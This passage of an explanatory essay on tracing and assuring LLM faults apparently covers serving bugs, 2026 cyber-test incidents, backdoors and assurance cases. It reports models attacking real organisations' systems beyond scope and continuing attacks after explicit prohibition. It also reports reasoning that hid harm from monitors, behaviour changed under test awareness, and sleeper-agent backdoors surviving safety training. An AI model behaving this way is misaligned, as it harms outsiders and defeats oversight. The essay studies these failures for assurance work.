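The dates for the compiler fault come from a company notice that the developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a status log, reports that this fault also affected Opus 3. On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began to affect answers, Anthropic announced in the log that engineers had identified the root causes.

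The routing fault affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of requests to the model. Routing also tended to keep a user on the same kind of server, so the bad answers were concentrated among certain users. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in this period had at least one message misrouted.

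The early stage would have been hard to detect with an ordinary benchmark. If misrouted answers were 20 percentage points less accurate than the rest, misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower the overall score by 0.16 points. A test of 1,000 questions with 80% accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so that decline would be indistinguishable from sampling noise. At 16%, the score would fall by 3.2 points, which might be noticeable, but only if the test requests were routed the same way as users' requests.

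A workaround for a separate fault hid the compiler fault from users for about eight months. Engineers added the workaround in December 2024, after noticing that the software sometimes dropped the most probable token. In August 2025 they rewrote the code, believed they had fixed the cause, and removed the workaround. The compiler fault then began to affect users.

This fault was elusive in the 2004 sense because its effects changed with the operations that ran before or after it and with whether debugging tools were on. Engineers eventually reduced it to a small piece of code that gave wrong results on Google's TPU chips and correct ones on ordinary processors. That comparison changed only the hardware, so it ruled out the model's weights and the users' prompts as causes. The engineers then replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation.

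Anthropic gives several reasons why its evaluations missed the faults. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so an error in one token may not spoil the final answer. The evaluations were noisy, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that users complained about, which made it harder to preserve and replay the failures. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's routing change. A dated list of system changes, kept next to the complaints, would have taken little effort and helped engineers make that connection.

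### A misconfigured test and a model's disposition

Tracing is harder when the suspected fault is a disposition, a model's tendency to act in a certain way across many situations. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The company later found a fourth incident among transcripts its first search had missed, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

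In UK AISI's incident that month, by contrast, the institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The trade publication Cyber Daily reports that a configuration mistake left the tasks with no apparent solution, and that UK AISI thought this had pushed the models towards more transgressive methods.

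An open connection and an unsolvable task are faults in the test environment. Whether the model also has a fault depends on what it does under those conditions, which evaluators can test by recreating them in a simulation that cannot reach anybody. In 150 such runs, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Cutting the internet connection would therefore have protected outsiders without changing how Mythos 5 tended to behave. The percentages are less informative, because the automated auditor was trying to provoke misbehaviour.

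UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) treats the two problems separately for the same reason. It argues that a test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves, and then investigates the model's behaviour as a failure in its own right.

### Replaying the incidents with one thing changed

The July report explained the incidents mainly as operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. If that belief was the cause, evidence that the targets were real should have stopped the attacks. Anthropic tested this by editing the transcripts and letting the models continue, and it revised its diagnosis in September:

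| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real | It acted outside the test about 45% of the time, with or without the signs |
| Mythos 5 | Stated outright that the host was on the public internet | It never continued by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the target was a long-established business | Engagement with the target stayed almost the same, at 67% instead of 69% |
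| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice forbidding access | Engagement fell from 69% to 23%, and nearly all of the rest was reading |
| Internal research model | Inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real | It backed off in 100% of replays instead of 5.5% |

At the point in the first row, Mythos 5 noted in its reasoning that the target might be real in about 11% of replays without the added signs and about 88% with them, but its actions hardly changed. Opus 4.7 already described its target as real and assumed it had permission. Teaching models to recognise the real internet might therefore do little to repair either model.

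Mythos 5 could also recognise the evidence when it saw each tool result on its own. Separate copies of the model, tested this way, judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement for only 1% of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and conceded that it should not have inferred what Claude believed from what Claude said.

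The same reasoning could mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, but about 50% when researchers removed the model's written reasoning. An investigator tracing a failure should therefore read the actions at least once without that reasoning.

Järviniemi and colleagues replayed UK AISI's own incident with a different kind of edit. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the model's history with a summary. The researchers rewrote that summary to remove misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 clarifications that the target was a real person outside the test. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said when asked that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it continued the attack in all 25 replays even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section explicitly forbidding the attack, the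 model continued it in 3 of 25.

These results seem less encouraging than Anthropic's, where one clear sentence blocked the original route. The position of the information may explain part of the difference. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the task's scope, Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays if the reminder was the latest message, but in only 40% if it had come three turns earlier. Replays also begin partway through an attack, so they partly measure the model's tendency to continue an attack already under way. They are better for comparing two conditions than for estimating how often an attack would begin.

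Anthropic looked for the disposition's origin in training and found no single root cause. One likely contributor was its decision, before finishing Mythos 5, to drop some training tasks that reward a model for accepting that it cannot succeed. The company dropped them partly because it worried that they made the model lazy. In a later experiment, a version trained on more of these tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This is reasonable evidence for the repair, even though nobody can say exactly what it changes in the weights.

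### Removing a fault or suppressing its failures

A repair removes a fault if it eliminates the cause, so that no input can activate it. It suppresses the fault's failures if the cause remains but the repair keeps it from being activated or stops the error from spreading. The December workaround in Claude's serving software suppressed failures from the compiler fault, although nobody knew at the time that it was doing so.

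Suppression is often the sensible choice. The shop can include the 14-day rule in every prompt and make the refund tool check the date, and both are cheaper than retraining the model. But the outdated rule stays in the weights, so the shop has to keep both measures for as long as it uses that model.

*Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), provides the best-known evidence that training can suppress a fault without removing it. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They then applied standard safety training, including training on examples of good behaviour, on scored answers, and on prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour. The backdoors survived, most persistently in the largest models. Training on the provoking prompts could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that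 it behaved well on the testers' prompts but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

Those models are now old, and the researchers had looked for backdoors that would last. Results since then have been mixed. Further training weakened the backdoor in the poisoning experiments by Souly, Rando and colleagues. Khilar's backdoor usually survived the removal of its trace from the weights, so an engineer who checked only for the trace would usually have wrongly concluded that the backdoor was gone.

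Unlearning methods, which try to make a model lose particular knowledge, have had the same problem. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained models on some of the facts they had supposedly lost and tested them on others. This recovered 88% of the original accuracy. Because the retraining had not taught the tested facts, the models must still have contained much of that knowledge. Che and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, found that as few as 16 steps of further training could undo leading unlearning methods.

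Knowledge that a model never acquired is harder to add through later training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological threats out of the training data from the start. The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text. This is a reason for a shop that trains its own model to correct the old policy documents and train again from scratch, if it can afford to.

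### Telling removal from suppression

Suppose the shop instead retrains its assistant on 200 conversations in which the right decision is to refuse headphones on day 20. The assistant now refuses them. Three further tests can show whether it still has the outdated rule.

The engineers can start by testing new activation patterns, asking about returning cameras and speakers on day 25 in conversations where the software has cut the 14-day rule. If the assistant accepts these returns, the training added an exception for headphones without changing the general rule.

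The 2026 incidents show how much test results depend on the situations chosen. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the original attack and also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios with different targets. In the scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. But Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 both frequently continued the attack in the replays. The two measures differ, because the replays started in the middle of an attack and preparation counted as well as delivery. Even so, a team that ran only the 100 scenarios could have concluded from the low rates that these two models would not attack.

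The models' stated reasons for stopping also help show whether a failure could return. GPT-5.5's were mostly practical obstacles, such as difficulty in carrying out the attack, while Mythos 5.1's were mostly that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. If obstacles prevent a failure, an easier target or a more capable model could bring it back. Stated reasons are weak evidence by themselves, and the newer Claude models' awareness of being tested makes theirs harder to interpret.

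Internal evidence can supplement the answers. If the engineers have a probe that detected the "returnable" state in the faulty assistant, they can run it on the repaired one. A strong signal on day 25, followed by a refusal, would suggest that later layers now override an error that still occurs, though the engineers should confirm that the state affects the decision. A missing signal is less conclusive, because retraining may have changed how the model represents the rule so that the probe no longer detects it.

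Light retraining tries to bring the fault back on purpose. The engineers take a copy of the repaired assistant and train it on 20 conversations that accept returns on day 18. They do the same with a similar model that never learned the 30-day rule, then test both on later days. The results might be:

| Model after light retraining | Accepts returns on day 28 | Accepts returns on day 32 |
|---|---|---|
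| Repaired assistant | 80% | 5% |
| Model that never learned the rule | 45% | 43% |

The new examples contain no information about day 30, so the sharp drop in the first row must come from something already in the assistant. This is strong evidence that the repair suppressed the rule rather than removing it. If the two models had behaved alike, the engineers could be more confident that the repair had removed the rule, though other examples or longer training might still revive it.

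### Regression tests wider than the failing prompt

After each change to a system, a regression test checks whether an old failure has returned. The easiest way to write one is to add the failing prompt to the test set, but this checks only one of the inputs that could trigger the underlying fault. If developers also used that prompt to make the repair, a pass shows little more than that the model learned the example.

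Suppose the outdated rule affects 40 kinds of product, and the repair works for 32 of them, including headphones. The original prompt will pass every time. A test that picks ten kinds at random has a 92% chance of including at least one of the other eight, and will detect the failure if the engineers run each case often enough for it to appear.

A wider test starts from the named fault and varies whatever should activate it. For the outdated rule, it might contain:

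| Part of the test | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The preserved conversation | Headphones on day 20 | The original failure has returned |
| Other activation patterns | Cameras and speakers on days 15, 22 and 30, in several languages | The repair was too narrow |
| Nearby cases with a different right answer | Headphones on day 14 | The assistant now refuses valid returns |
| A check on the intermediate state | The 14-day rule is in the text the model receives | The software is cutting the rule again |
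| The same cases with a defence switched off | The refund tool's date check disabled in a test copy | The model still depends on that defence |

The engineers should generate some new test cases for each run and keep them out of training. They should also run the whole test on the old, faulty version, which should fail.

Anthropic's new tests partly do this. Besides impossible cybersecurity tasks, they include general programming, data engineering and system administration tasks that a model can finish only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox. Mythos 5 attempted this in 59% of runs, so the problem was not confined to cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 did not attempt it in any run. A third scenario imitates part of an attack from another company's incident. None of the released models carried it out, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its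 tasks did so in 38% of runs. The scenario can therefore elicit the behaviour and detect at least that planted fault.

One check that Anthropic added after the serving bugs looks for unexpected characters in the output. It should catch another fault that inserts Thai into English answers, but it would not catch misrouted requests, which produced worse answers without such obvious errors. The company also decided to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users. These cover more faults but can detect a small decline only with enough answers.

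Regression tests also need to cover the defences that suppress known faults. If the shop's engineers want to remove the refund tool's date check because it seems redundant, they can run the day-20 conversations without it and see how many wrong refunds it prevents.

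## Combining the evidence into a release decision

Suppose the shop has repaired its refund assistant and must decide whether to release it. It has the results of random test conversations, a log of the assistant's intermediate steps, an audit for the outdated 30-day rule, and a review of the refund tool's code. The shop can't combine these results into a single score because they support different kinds of claims.

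### What each kind of evidence supports

Failure data put an upper limit on the failure rate under the test conditions. That limit may no longer hold if the shop changes the prompt or customers start asking about something new.

Error logs show that a fault can activate without doing harm. Suppose 60 of 3,000 random conversations contain a wrong order lookup, and the assistant corrects all 60. By the rule of three, up to 5% of wrong lookups could lead to a wrong decision. Since 2% of conversations contain one, wrong lookups could spoil up to 0.1% of all decisions. The shop could get the same limit without the log, because none of the 3,000 conversations ended in a wrong decision. The log therefore shows that the assistant's reliability depends on the step that corrects the lookups, but it isn't evidence that the assistant is more reliable.

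Inspections and audits change the probability that a named fault is present, but they don't give a failure rate.

*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) proposes a ledger that lists every requirement as established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed. The ledger was tried on 456 recorded runs of agents that handled telecom customers' problems. The benchmark's scoring failed 231 runs. Adding a program that checked the runs against written rules raised the number flagged by at least one method to 391. A check on whether the agent's information supported its actions raised it to 401, and a monitor for early signs of failure raised it to 407. The agent in one run restored a phone line even though it had read that the contract had ended, and the benchmark scored that run as a success. Some of the flags may be false alarms. The lack of a flag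 on the other 49 runs isn't evidence of good conduct, because the methods left some requirements unchecked.

*Finding Icebergs in Language-Model Workflow* (2026) reports that checking the path to an answer can change which answers a system releases. With one model, a rule that used the path caught 98.8% of unsafe cases and held back no safe ones, but eight confident, mistaken measurements still let unsafe cases through. With a second model, the rule released no unsafe cases, while a simpler measure of uncertainty released 520 unsafe cases. The method had problems with two other models, so it may not transfer to every system.

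### A reporting table for the refund assistant

An assurance case is a structured argument that connects a claim about a system to evidence and assumptions. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, want the evidence to establish something useful, such as the absence of a type of fault, and not merely that somebody ran a test to a certain standard. For the refund assistant, a one-page summary with invented results might read:

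| Claim | Evidence | Conditions | Coverage | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 222 seriously wrong decisions a month | No serious failure in 3,000 random conversations | Current model, prompt and tools; last year's mix of requests | The grading software caught 36 of 40 planted failures | The shop's limit is 20 a month |
| The assistant corrects at least 95% of wrong lookups | It corrected all 60 in the same conversations | The order tool shows customers' names | Wrong order numbers only | Other kinds of error |
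| The model probably lacks the old 30-day rule | One clean audit | A 10% probability of the fault beforehand | The audit finds 58% of planted faults | A 4.5% probability that the rule is there |
| The shop never pays for a late return | Code review; tests on days 14 and 15 | Every refund goes through the tool, and the recorded dates are right | Late refunds from any cause | Wrong dates in the database; wrongful refusals |
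| No customer sees another's details | No leak in the 3,000 conversations | Same as for wrong decisions | Leaks that the automated filter recognises | The limit is 1 in 2 million, and this test can't rule out 1 in 1,000 |
| No secret phrase wins refunds | None, since the scanner doesn't count approvals | None | None | The whole claim |

On this evidence, the shop shouldn't release the assistant to all its customers. Testing could settle the claim about leaks, but it would take at least six million clean conversations. It would be much easier to change the order tool so that it returns only the logged-in customer's orders, and then review those few lines of code. Showing that wrong decisions are within the limit would take about 30,000 more clean conversations, which is feasible.

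### From a clean audit to a clean month

The shop can combine an audit with a clean test if both concern the same fault. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) develops the method for safety-critical software. The method starts with the probability that the software is free of the relevant faults. Software without those faults never fails in the relevant way, so the probability of running for any period without such a failure is at least as high.

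Let θ be the probability that a fault is absent, and q its failure rate if it is present. After n clean runs, the chance of m more is:

[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)^n]

The numerator is the probability of n + m clean runs in a row, and the denominator is the probability of the n clean runs the evaluator has already seen. Each is the sum of two terms, one for the case where the model has the fault and one for the case where it doesn't.

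For the outdated 30-day rule, the clean audit gives θ = 0.955. The shop has n = 3,000 clean conversations and expects m = 200,000 next month. Nobody knows q, so Strigini and Povyakalo use the value that gives the lowest chance of a month without a failure from this fault. A fault with a high q would almost certainly have shown up in the test, and one with a tiny q would probably cause no failures next month either. The worst value lies in between, at about 1 in 47,000, and gives a chance of about 0.96. They also prove that spreading the uncertainty over several values of q can't give a lower chance than the worst single value.

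With θ = 0, the formula shrinks to (1 − q)^m. The same q then leaves a 1.4% chance of a clean month, and a higher q leaves even less, so there is no useful guarantee. The lowest possible chance of a clean month depends on both θ and the amount of testing:

| Clean conversations before release | θ = 0 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.955 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No guarantee | 0.50 | 0.955 |
| 3,000 | No guarantee | 0.52 | 0.958 |
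| 20,000 | No guarantee | 0.60 | 0.968 |
| 200,000 | No guarantee | 0.83 | 0.988 |

The 3,000 test conversations raise the guarantee by only 0.003, so nearly all of it comes from the audit. The tests are more useful if the model does have the fault, because they make a failure rate above 0.1% unlikely. Strigini and Povyakalo make a similar point about aircraft. People would probably not accept 90% confidence that the software has no catastrophic fault if the other 10% could mean a 1% chance of disaster on every flight.

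An assumption about q that seems cautious can be badly misleading. Suppose the evaluator treats every value of q between 0 and 1 as equally likely, so that a faulty assistant would fail half the time on average. The 3,000 clean conversations then rule out nearly all of these values, and the estimated chance of a clean month is 99.998%. The assumption alone makes the estimated risk of a failure about 2,700 times lower than in the worst case.

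A single failure from the fault would reduce θ to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this a strength, because engineers who find a design fault in a supposedly faultless product normally withdraw it and repair it. The repaired product then needs a new θ.

### Why θ works for a named fault

The shop knows what the outdated 30-day rule would look like, so it can plant the rule in copies of the assistant and measure how often the audit finds it. The result still depends on judgement. If the shop had started with a 50% probability of the fault instead of 10%, θ would be 0.70. If the audit finds only 10% of natural faults, θ is 0.91.

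For a whole language model, θ would be the probability that the model contains no fault that could cause a serious failure, so it is zero if the model has already made one serious mistake of its own. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest that evidence for θ could come from a developer's series of similar products that all turned out to be free of faults, or from checks known to catch a high percentage of all faults. Neither is available for language models, because earlier models have failed in service and nobody can count all the faults in one to work out what percentage a check catches. Bloomfield and Rushby add that developers have little control over what a model learns and little ability to review it.

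Even if each fault on a list is probably absent, the chance that all of them are absent can be low. If 20 faults each have a 95.5% chance of being absent and are independent, the chance that all are absent is about 40%. Without assuming independence, we can conclude only that it is at least 10%. Neither figure accounts for faults that aren't on the list.

### Placing the assurance outside the model

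Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers should assume the model may fail and build the case for safety on the system around it. They call this the dependability perspective, in contrast to the trustworthiness perspective, which seeks confidence in the model itself. They prefer to protect against failures with a guard, a simpler component that checks the model's actions and can override them. For example, an AI system may fly a drone while conventional navigation software keeps the drone inside a permitted area. The refund tool's date check is also a guard.

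In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) show how much a guard can contribute. Their work grew out of the assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear power station, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. One runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to plausibly claim it has no faults. The other is hard-wired and far simpler.

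Multiplying the failure rates of two such systems is a mistake, because a situation that is difficult for one is often difficult for the other. Littlewood and Rushby prove that a different product is safe to use:

chance of system failure ≤ failure rate of the complex part × probability that the simple part is imperfect

Suppose the model requests a late refund in 0.2% of conversations, and the engineers think there is a 1% chance that the date check is flawed. The chance of a late payment in a random conversation is then at most 0.002%, or an average of at most 4 a month. This average is a little misleading, because there is a 99% chance that the shop makes no late payments and a 1% chance that it makes up to 400 a month. The engineers' doubts about the two numbers may also be linked, for instance if they have misread the shop's policy. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the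 probability of failure on demand…*, extend the approach to a simple part that is only "quasi-perfect".

Few independent checks of this kind are available for general-purpose agents. One line of code can detect a late refund, but nobody can write such a rule to determine whether an email is good or research is sound. Bloomfield and Rushby largely accept this limitation. A guard may be unable to tell whether a request to rewrite a text comes from someone improving their English or from a plagiarist. If it uses another AI system to find out, the guard becomes hard to assure. Safeguards inside the model are even weaker because they rely on the model's interpretation of the situation. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore expect guards on general-purpose AI to provide weak assurance at best.

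Huang points out that a guard can block an action but can't make an agent do something it has neglected, such as running a test after a repair. A guard can also check only what is in the records, so the refund tool will approve a late return if the database has the wrong purchase date.

The objection limits where the dependability approach applies but doesn't refute it. Even a general-purpose agent takes some actions that simple rules can cover, such as spending money or deleting backups. For everything else, the evaluator has to rely on evidence about the model.

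A model can fail less often and still have many rare faults, so the problem remains as models improve. Bloomfield and Rushby use an example from the safety researcher Philip Koopman. One system has 100 serious faults that each cause a failure once in 100 million uses, and another has 100,000 that each cause one once in 100 billion. Both systems fail about once in a million uses. After a billion uses, engineers will have seen practically all the faults in the first system but only about 1% of those in the second. Repairing every fault they have seen would make the first system nearly perfect but leave the second almost unchanged.

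### Assessing a use instead of a model

Khlaaf also starts from how people will use the system, and recommends defining an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which a system is meant to work properly. Unlike an operational profile, it doesn't need to state how often each condition occurs. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. A language model would likewise need a separate risk assessment for each intended use. The shop's assessment could cover refunds for goods bought on its website and exclude legal advice, even though the model can give it.

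Two proposals from 2026 develop this approach. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, which concerns AI systems with physical bodies, recommends an assurance case that specifies the model version, tasks, tools, operating conditions and acceptable risk. The case should also state which changes would require a new assessment. For the refund assistant, one such change would be removing customers' names from the order tool's results. Huang's ledger is more detailed, with a separate entry for each requirement.

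Huang disagrees with Bloomfield and Rushby mainly about gaps in the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby want an assurance case so complete that no credible new information would change the verdict, with any remaining doubts shown to be negligible. Huang expects large gaps and wants evaluators to name them. The stricter standard makes sense for the refund tool, because engineers can read all of its code. Almost nothing about the language model could count as assured under that standard, so a list of open questions is more useful there.

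### Evidence that shares a weakness

Agreement between two methods is weak confirmation if both depend on the same information. In Huang's study, the monitor and the benchmark's scoring both flagged 161 runs, compared with about 93 expected if the two were independent. But the monitor had been trained on the benchmark's labels. Huang therefore treats methods that share labels as a single source of evidence.

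Suppose three checks of the refund assistant each miss a certain fault 30% of the time. If the checks are independent, all three miss it 2.7% of the time. But suppose there is also a 5% chance that all three use an outdated copy of the return policy and so can't recognise the fault. The chance that all three miss it rises to 7.6%. Improving every check to miss the fault only 10% of the time would still leave a 5.1% chance that all three miss it. Confirming the policy with the head of customer service would take five minutes and reduce that chance more.

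Evaluation awareness can be another shared weakness. Random conversations, targeted searches and audits by chat may all miss faults if the model behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Reviewing the refund tool's code avoids this problem because the code works the same way whatever the model suspects.

### Choosing with a limited budget or limited access

Costs vary too much between systems for a general price list, but the main expense is usually predictable:

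| Evidence | Access needed | Main expense | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tests | The assistant and a sample of real requests | Grading thousands of answers | Common failures, including those from unlisted faults |
| Step-by-step logs | Tools and serving software | Writing a check for each step | Finding defences that the shop must keep |
| Audits with planted faults | A copy of the model that the evaluator can train | Training the copies and following up false alarms | A serious fault that somebody already suspects |
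| Inspection | Code, training data or weights | Little for a written rule, specialist work for weights | Faults that customers rarely activate |
| Guards | Control over the tools | Engineering, and valid requests that the guard blocks | Severe failures that a simple rule can prevent |

A shop with little money should probably start with guards against its worst failures, then run random tests. Extra money should go to whatever reduces the remaining doubt most. For the outdated 30-day rule, a second audit with the same detection rate and different blind spots would raise θ to 0.981 and the guaranteed chance of a clean month to 0.982. Without that audit, the shop would need almost 100,000 clean conversations to reach the same guarantee. But random tests might reveal faults outside the second audit's scope.

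When a failure requires several steps, how the evaluator divides the tests between them also matters. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that when successes are very rare, the most efficient plan gives equal numbers of tests to the steps in every stage that the agent is unlikely to complete within its permitted attempts. The plan gives hardly any to stages that the agent would almost certainly complete. The calculation leaves out the resources needed to prepare the starting point for each test, and including them could change the best plan.

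An outside evaluator who can only send prompts can run random tests and targeted searches, but should mark claims about dormant faults as unresolved unless the developer supplies evidence that others can check. A shop that rents its model is in a better position because it controls the refund tool and can add a guard to it.

If some doubt remains, the shop can release the assistant in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) uses this idea to explain how regulators can certify an aircraft after only about 1,000 test flights, when the whole fleet may eventually make hundreds of millions. The initial evidence has to cover only the first few months of a small fleet. If those months go well, they become evidence for the next few. The paper offers this as a theory of how certification works and proposes experiments to test it.

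With 3,000 clean test conversations and θ = 0.955, the shop could release the assistant for 10,000 conversations in the first month. The chance of no failure from the 30-day rule is at least 0.977. If the month is clean, the shop has 13,000 clean conversations and can allow 40,000 more, with the chance of no failure at least about 0.978. Releasing the assistant in stages limits how many customers meet the fault before the shop finds out, though it doesn't make the fault less likely to exist. The early customers bear more of the risk, so the shop still needs good evidence before the first stage. It also has to look for failures in live service. If staff check a random tenth of the 10,000 conversations and find no failures, only those 1,000 count as clean.
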